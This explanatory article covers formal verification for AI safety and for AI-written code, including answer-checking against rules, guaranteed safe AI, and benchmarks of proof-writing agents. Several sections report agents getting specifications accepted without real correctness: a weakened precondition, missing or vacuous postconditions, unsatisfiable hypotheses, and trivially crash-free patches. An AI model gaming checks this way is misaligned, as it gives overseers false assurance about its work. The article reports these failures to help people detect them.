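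Using integers instead of real numbers doesn't make the search easy. Deciding properties of ReLU networks over the real numbers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) uses a logic of fixed-width integers whose satisfiability problem is also NP-complete. Most weights in the competition's traffic-sign networks are +1 or −1, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems.

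### Why "the model is honest" has no formula

A language model is also a neural network, so in principle a verifier could prove bounds on its outputs. But a VNN-LIB formula can constrain only the numbers in a network's inputs, outputs and inner layers. Honesty is a relation between what a model asserts and what it takes to be true, and nobody knows how to express that relation in terms of those numbers.

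VNN-LIB 2.0 lets an engineer constrain a number inside the network. If researchers found a number that tends to be high when a model deceives people, a verifier could try to prove that it stays below 0.5 for a range of inputs. The proof would not show that the number tracks deception in every case, so a model might still deceive people while the number is low.

The safeNLP problems involve a simpler property, but results about it still don't fully carry over to sentences. These networks classify sentences, for example to recognize medical questions, after another model has turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated variants of each sentence, drew the smallest box around their numbers, and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. However, a counterexample may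 not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

### Checking a language model's answer against written rules

A more practical approach leaves the model alone and checks each answer. Suppose a depot's rule is that people may drive the test vehicle exactly when they have a license and at least 12 months' experience. With an integer "months" and Booleans "licensed" and "mayDrive", the rule becomes

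mayDrive ⇔ (licensed ∧ months ≥ 12).

A driver describes their situation and asks whether they may drive, and a language model answers "yes". A second step translates the facts and the answer into the same variables. The solver then runs two queries, one that adds the answer to the rule and the facts, and one that adds its negation:

| Facts in the question | With the answer "yes" | With its negation | Verdict |
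|---|---|---|---|
| licensed, 10 months | unsat | sat | the answer contradicts the rule |
| licensed, 14 months | sat | unsat | the answer follows from the rule |
| 14 months, license not mentioned | sat | sat | the facts don't settle the question |

If both queries are unsatisfiable, the rules or the facts contradict each other.

Amazon sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on verifying financial answers, the service implements a method by Bayless and colleagues in which a language model translates written policies into SMT-LIB. AWS explains that the checks return findings but don't block an answer, so the customer's application must show it, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. The method needs precise rules and doesn't suit subjective decisions, as HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows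 with automated reasoning checks* (2025) points out.

AWS claims in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. "Up to" makes this a best case, and a single accuracy figure can hide the most important error, which is approving wrong answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check approves all the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 99%, but it approves a tenth of the wrong answers. Customers should therefore ask how often the service approves wrong answers to questions like theirs.

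Most such errors probably come from the translation, not the solver. If a driver writes "I've been here for nearly a year" and the translator sets months to 12, the solver reasons correctly from that value but reaches the wrong verdict. Sentences can also have several meanings. "Every driver has tested a vehicle" may mean that they all tested the same vehicle or that each tested a possibly different one.

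*FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes checking the translation itself. The tool uses fixed linguistic rules to derive possible readings of a sentence, and certifies a model's formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of those readings. If the tool can't decide, it abstains. The guarantee assumes that a person would accept every reading the rules produce. Even then, a certified formula may express a reading that the sentence's author didn't intend.

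A second language model can also judge the answer directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, argues that this makes soundness probabilistic, because a learned judge sometimes accepts wrong answers. With a solver, at least the step from formulas to verdict is reliable.

Translation is less of a problem when the model acts through software, because a request to a program already has named fields with types. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker, verified in Lean, that decides whether a policy allows each action an AI agent proposes. The checker bases each decision on the current state and the agent's earlier actions. Its guarantee depends on the policy and on the data it accepts without checking, so someone still has to review both.

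None of these checks establishes that a model is honest. In the depot example, the solver shows only that the answer agrees with the rule and the stated facts. The driver may still have lied about the license, and the model may have answered "yes" for a bad reason.

### Proving an AI system safe relative to a world model

Checking answers against rules doesn't cover what happens after an AI system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach with three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee might be that, according to the world model, the probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most one in a million.

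A small version of this already exists for controllers. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a neural network that controls a simulated drone. A second network assigns each state a number, which should keep falling as the drone approaches a stable position, much like the termination measure of a loop. The world model is a third network, trained to approximate the drone's motion. Two tools settled all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 regions and finding violations in 12. The 68 proofs are about the approximation, so they apply to the drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

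The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for open-ended settings. To prove that a general-purpose assistant causes no serious harm, you would need a model of how people react to what it writes, what they do with it, and what others do in response. No proof can show that such a model is accurate, because that is an empirical question. The guarantee doesn't cover any route to harm that the model omits.

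One reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that the model doesn't have to be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. It can also err on the side of caution by allowing more outcomes than can occur. For example, a model used to show that a vehicle stops in time can assume the worst grip the tires might have, without representing the weather.

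This works when the worst case is still manageable, but it is much less convincing for the assistant. If the model allows for every possible human reaction, any sentence might lead to disaster, so the verifier can't prove that any useful assistant is safe.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues instead that agents can learn world models in a form suited to verification and refine them through experience. It cites research that measures the error of such models. But the error measured in familiar situations may poorly predict the error in unfamiliar ones. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes a further safeguard, monitoring software that compares what happens with the model's predictions and reports anomalies. A monitor can prompt a switch to a simpler backup controller, which helps if the anomaly appears before the harm.

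### The ARIA programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the British research agency ARIA, was to be the largest test of these ideas. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

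The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. ARIA therefore canceled the selection of a specialized machine-learning team and moved the £18 million to verification tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

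Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that many AI agents can use to model and verify critical software and equipment.

ARIA has therefore moved its main effort from guarantees about AI systems' behavior to guarantees about what they produce. This avoids much of the objection about world models, because a firewall's environment is far easier to describe than an assistant's. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy grids and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme ends in late 2027, and its plans no longer center on demonstrating the gatekeeper.

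## Verifying code written by AI

The AI agents that write programs can also write specifications and proofs for them, as they did for the xv6 kernel and the compression library lean-zip. The work usually takes the form of a loop:

1. A language model turns a request into a specification.
2. It writes a program and whatever the proof needs. In Dafny or Verus, that means loop invariants, assertions and lemmas. In Lean or Rocq, it means a complete proof.
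3. A verifier accepts the result or returns errors, such as a postcondition it could not prove.
4. The model revises its work and submits it again, until the verifier accepts or the budget runs out.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

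### What a person still has to read

Suppose an agent writes the 8-bit speed limiter and responds to the verifier's overflow errors with the same two repairs as before. It changes the test to d > 100 − v, then adds the precondition armed || v + d <= 127, and the verifier accepts the program.

The last repair changed the specification, not the program. That change is reasonable if callers can guarantee the new condition. But the agent could also have added the precondition "armed", which forbids every unarmed call, and the verifier would have accepted that too.

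The verifier checks the program and the proof against the specification, but it can't check whether the specification matches what the person wanted, so a person has to read the specification. They need to read the program only for matters that the specification leaves out, such as running time.

Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that nobody has to read the proof, because once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. But he notes that badly structured proofs take more work to repair after the code changes, and very complicated ones can exhaust the checker's memory. A proof can also contain shortcuts. In Dafny, the attribute {:axiom} adds a statement without proof and {:verify false} switches checking off, so a person or a program has to search for both.

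### How often the loop succeeds

The Vericoding benchmark of September 2025 supplied finished specifications, so models didn't have to write their own. The models tested wrote verified programs for 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates are not a fair comparison of the languages. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

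VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of 946 programming problems in Rust, also requires the model to write the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 687 of its problems, which are short LeetCode-style exercises. An attempt succeeds only if the program and its proof are correct, the precondition is right, and the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.5% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.7, with one try per problem, on 1.9%.

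Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, uses seven agents that all run on Opus 4.7. One splits the problem into components, others write specifications and programs in Dafny, and another runs the repair loop. Dafny then translates the verified programs into Rust. VCG succeeded on 7.8% of its attempts, but it could repair its work and the models it was compared with had different budgets, so the figures don't show which method is best. More useful is where VCG's attempts failed:

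| Stage | Attempts left | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 6,870 | 100% |
| Dafny verified every component | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| The program also passed hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| The specification also passed the benchmark's checks | 535 | 7.8% |

Most attempts failed because VCG could not produce a fully verified program. But of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests, 59% failed at the last stage. These programs appear to work and their proofs are valid, but their contracts do not match the problem's requirements. A model that is better at proofs would fail less often at the second stage, but not necessarily at the last.

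### Three levels of "verified"

In 2025, Yue Li and colleagues proposed having a language model write a program in Dafny, verify it and then translate it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced this method with Opus 4.7 and sorted the results into three levels. At level 1, Dafny accepts the program. At level 2, the program also has at least one postcondition. At level 3, at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function defined in the specification.

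| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1, share of attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2, share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Level 3, share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

All three benchmarks consist of small programming exercises. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted almost every program, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny proved that the program terminates and that every array access is in range, but not that the program returns the right answer.

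The likely reason is that the model imitated the prompt's example, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method. The example has no postcondition. It lists the expected results for a few inputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Li and colleagues' method therefore worked as designed, but the 99.1% figure is misleading if read as the share of programs that are correct.

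Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests, so most were right, or nearly right, without a meaningful proof. But only 1,270 passed a stricter set of tests. Dafny had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 verified programs failed the stricter tests.

### Why a missing reference doesn't mean an empty specification

Level 3 is a test of form. A short program can perform it in under ten milliseconds by looking for names, without running a solver. The limiter shows what the test can and can't detect. Suppose the specification file defines this predicate:

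```
predicate LimitCorrect(v: int, d: int, armed: bool, r: int)
{
  r == (if armed && v + d > 100 then 100 else v + d)
}
```

An agent might then write any of the following postconditions:

| Postcondition of Limit | Reaches level 3? | Would Dafny accept the body r := 0? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| r >= 0 | no | yes |
| the formula inside LimitCorrect, written out | no | no |
| LimitCorrect(v, d, armed, r) | yes | no |
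| LimitCorrect(v, d, armed, r), if the file defines it only as r >= 0 | yes | yes |

The third postcondition is as good as the fourth, but it fails the test because it doesn't use the predicate's name. The fifth passes but is nearly worthless. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both errors, so their 1.9% is not the share of programs with a meaningful specification. On HumanEval that share is at most 5.3%, because a program without a postcondition has no specification of its result.

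The test is still useful in a system that keeps specifications in a separate file. In an audit of an early version of VCG, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed the test. In one example, the file properly defined the right answer, but the program's only postcondition was that the result is not negative, and the program returned 0.

VCG now rejects every component below level 3. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on MBPP-Rust, another set of small exercises. On VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are the most obvious explanation, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves could also be responsible. Vempaty and colleagues did not separate these causes.

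### Contracts that permit several results

Looking for names can't reveal a weak predicate, but a verifier often can. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it permits exactly one result for every allowed input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. To prove that a specification is strong, their tool calls the procedure twice with the same inputs. For the limiter, this amounts to:

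```
method Check(v: int, d: int, armed: bool)
  requires v >= 0 && d >= 0
{
  var r1 := Limit(v, d, armed);
  var r2 := Limit(v, d, armed);
  assert r1 == r2;
}
```

Dafny checks the assertion using only what the contract specifies about each call. The assertion fails under the limiter's first contract, which allows r1 to be 0 and r2 to be 90, but passes under the contract that states the result exactly.

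An assertion can fail even when the specification is strong enough, because Dafny may fail to find a proof. The tool therefore makes small changes to the program, keeps the versions that still meet the contract, and runs them alongside the original. If a changed version and the original return different results for an allowed input, the contract permits both results.

One program in the study calculates how many rungs you have to add to a ladder so that no step is higher than a given distance. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, but the benchmark it comes from had labeled its specification strong. The tool replaced the whole program with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

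Silva and colleagues produced such evidence for 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis. They found 3,323 of the specifications (85%) to be weak. For 638 methods, the evidence contradicted the benchmark's label. Among the single-method VeriEquivBench files, 70.2% of the specifications labeled strong were weak. The people who labeled Dafny-Synthesis by hand got 20 of 218 labels wrong, and in 19 of those cases they labeled a weak specification as strong.

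This is a concern for anyone who relies on a person to read the specification, since a contract that permits too much is easy to mistake for a complete one. The problem also occurs outside small exercises. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work on IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose human-written specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still verified.

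However, a specification can be weak in this sense without being bad, as when it lets a binary search return any position of a repeated value. The 85% therefore overstates the share of bad specifications. A strong specification can also be bad, such as a contract that requires the limiter always to return 0.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest project so far avoided the problem by taking its specifications from fuzz tests that the developers of the verified libraries had already written, instead of asking the model for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented this joint work with Theorem, the company behind the lf-lean translation. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

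A fuzz test is a small program that passes a fuzzer's random input bytes to a library. A fuzz test for the 8-bit limiter might turn the first two bytes into values of v and d from 0 to 127, call the limiter with armed set to true, and assert that the result lies between 0 and 100. The wrapping limiter fails this test when both values are 100. The corresponding theorem is that the test passes for every input, not only those the fuzzer tries.

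Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system, called OSS-Verify, gets from the test to the theorem:

1. It compiles the library and the fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds run-time checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behavior into crashes.
2. It combines the machine code with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically. The theorem states that for every input under 64 MB the program ends normally, whatever the modeled operating system returns and wherever it places the program's data in memory.
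3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The system then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The fourth step creates an incentive like the one in the limiter example, because a program that does nothing is the easiest to prove crash-free. The developers therefore penalized patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited all patches.

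The theorem can cover more than crashes. Many fuzz tests contain their own assertions, for example that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A failed assertion crashes the program, so a proof that the program never crashes also proves that these assertions hold.

### Results and limits of the project

Claude proved the theorem for 239 fuzz tests. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical program had 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

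Trying to prove the theorems exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try. A proof can cover these inputs as easily as short ones because it treats the length as a variable.

Two other proofs covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for that format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof doesn't show that this description matches real Python, which has to be tested. The new interpreter and the standard one agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the rest were known edge cases.

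The guarantee has several limits:

- The models cover a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. Errors that arise from several threads, from libraries loaded at run time or from faulty hardware are outside the proof.
- Where Claude patched a library, the proof is about the patched version. People who run the old version still have the bug.
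- The 239 proofs are the successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove, so the number says nothing about how often an attempt succeeds.
- Anthropic is releasing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with parts of the trusted base that it had not published before. Outsiders can recheck those proofs for themselves.

Generating the proofs also uses many tokens, the units of text that language model users pay for. Lim and colleagues say that token costs must fall, among other changes, before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

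### A proof about one sequence of calls

The most serious limit is that a fuzz test usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order with the same settings every time. The test for the limiter always sets armed to true, so a proof about that test does not cover the unarmed limiter, where the 8-bit addition can also overflow.

Lim and colleagues constructed a more realistic example. A small library opens a block of data, reads pieces of it and closes it. The reading function should never return more bytes than remain, but because of a bug it compares the number requested with the total size rather than the number remaining. The fuzz test opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. All the data remains at the first read, so the two sizes are equal, the comparison is right and the theorem is true.

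Suppose a program reads 40 bytes from a block of 64, and then another 40. The second read starts at position 40. The library compares 40 with 64, allows the request and reads up to position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. Programs often read data in pieces like this. The proof is valid even though the library has a memory error, so calling the library "verified" will probably mislead users.

The researchers instead propose verification harnesses, which use the input bytes to choose each function call and its arguments. A harness skips calls that the library's rules forbid, such as reading after closing. Every permitted use of the library, including two reads of 40 bytes, then corresponds to some input, so the attempted proof would fail because of the bug.

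The harness has to exclude forbidden calls, because otherwise the proof would fail whenever a caller misuses the library. In Lim and colleagues' system, AI agents extract the rules for using the library from its code and documentation. The agents write the rules about order in a temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events, and use these formulas to check the harness. The researchers then inspected the results by hand. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the prover has to handle call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls. The researchers have therefore published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for other groups.

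OSS-Verify can run on 123 libraries without anyone thinking about what each library is for, because it adopts whatever the fuzz test covers. A broader theorem needs a specification of correct use, which an agent may get wrong.

### The same idea on ordinary processors

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a Lean proof for a program on x86 with glibc. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 had started the project in mid-September, using AI models guided by human experts.

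The x86 instruction set is much more complex than RISC-V's, and glibc does a lot before a program's own code begins. When starting a plain C program, glibc runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One function glibc runs during start-up is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. The version it used on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, with 4 jumps.

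The proof covers everything from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. By the theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck in glibc's start-up code, but the theorem still limits what the program can do before that, such as what it can print. The proof assumes a particular processor model. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

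Leip describes the release as a research preview, and it contains proofs about a few programs, not 123 libraries. It shows that such proofs are possible on a less convenient processor, but not yet that they can be done there with reasonable resources. The program still has to be single-threaded with glibc built in.

### When the model doesn't match the code

OSS-Verify and Zellic's project reason about the machine code itself. Many other projects have an agent rewrite the program in Lean or another formal language and prove theorems about the copy. If the copy is wrong, the theorems are about a program that nobody runs. (In this setting, people also call the copy a model, which is confusing when a language model wrote it.)

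In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to copy functions into Lean from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. One function counts the numbers from lo up to, but not including, hi. For steps of 1, it returns 1 + (hi − 1 − lo). The C code uses unsigned 64-bit integers, so for lo = −5 and hi = 0 the first subtraction wraps around to 2⁶⁴ − 1. The machine stores −5 as 2⁶⁴ − 5, so the second subtraction gives 4 and the function correctly returns 5. The Lean copy wraps the same way. A copy with mathematical integers would also return 5, but a proof about it would apply to the C code only under the unstated assumption that the wrapping is harmless.

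Before anyone tried to prove anything about a copy, the agents tested it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then had to review the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering 16% of CPython. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The tests are good evidence that the copies are accurate, but they don't cover every input, so a theorem about a copy may not hold for real Python on inputs that nobody tried.

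Concurrent systems are harder to describe accurately because the order of events varies from run to run. SysMoBench, a 2025 benchmark, has language models describe them in TLA+, a language for modeling how a system's state changes. It gives separate scores for whether the description is well formed, runs, matches the real code's behavior, and satisfies the expected invariants. The separate scores matter because a description can satisfy every invariant and still leave out the step in which the real system fails.

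A mistake in the formal copy of a program does less harm when the aim is to find bugs, because a programmer can check each bug in the real code and the mistake causes only a false alarm. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalize another Anthropic product in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss this case in *The proof is in the spec*. They accept that the bugs were real but object that a run like this doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct.

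### Hypotheses that nothing can satisfy

An agent can also make a theorem empty, like SP1's theorem for SLTI, by adding a hypothesis that no input satisfies. Suppose it can't prove that a program is safe for every natural number x, so it adds the hypothesis 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies this hypothesis, so the theorem covers no input. A reader who overlooks the type of x may think that the theorem covers at least one case, because the real number x ≈ 1.465 satisfies the hypothesis.

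Trying to prove "false" may not reveal this contradiction, because SMT solvers can't reliably decide arithmetic with exponents. It is safer to make the agent supply a concrete value that satisfies all the hypotheses, which is impossible for 3ˣ = 5.

### The optimists and the sceptics

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream, and wrote that he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code with its "artisanal bugs". So far he has been right about the effort proofs require. Verifying seL4 took more than ten person-years, while Claude's 239 proofs took weeks. His trust in the proof checker has also held up. None of the failures in the studies above is known to come from a checker accepting an invalid proof, although other parts of the trusted base have let false results through.

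Kleppmann wants the AI to prove that its code is correct, which assumes somebody has defined "correct". The loop pushes a model to find a proof but not to state the right theorem. In the HumanEval experiment, the model mostly stated no theorem about the result.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, as do Lim and colleagues. VCG's results support this only in part. Its attempts on VeriContest ended without a fully verified program 78% of the time, and the proof was still the larger obstacle for Opus 4.7 on those problems. The argument better fits the newest projects, which have proofs but leave open what those proofs cover.

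The sceptics' case is weakest for properties that mean the same thing in every program and strongest for those that depend on what one program is for, such as "adds the right number of rungs". Reading past the end of a block of memory is a mistake in any program, so a machine can generate that part of the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. The term covers both a proof for every input under 64 MB and a HumanEval program with no postcondition.

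When proofs are easy to produce, they can also be used to check the specification itself, though neither side emphasizes this. An agent can look for a second program that meets the same contract but returns a different result, as Silva and colleagues' tool does. The person in charge then only has to decide which result is right, such as whether a ladder with its first rung at height 463 needs 462 more rungs or none, instead of spotting what is missing from a formula.
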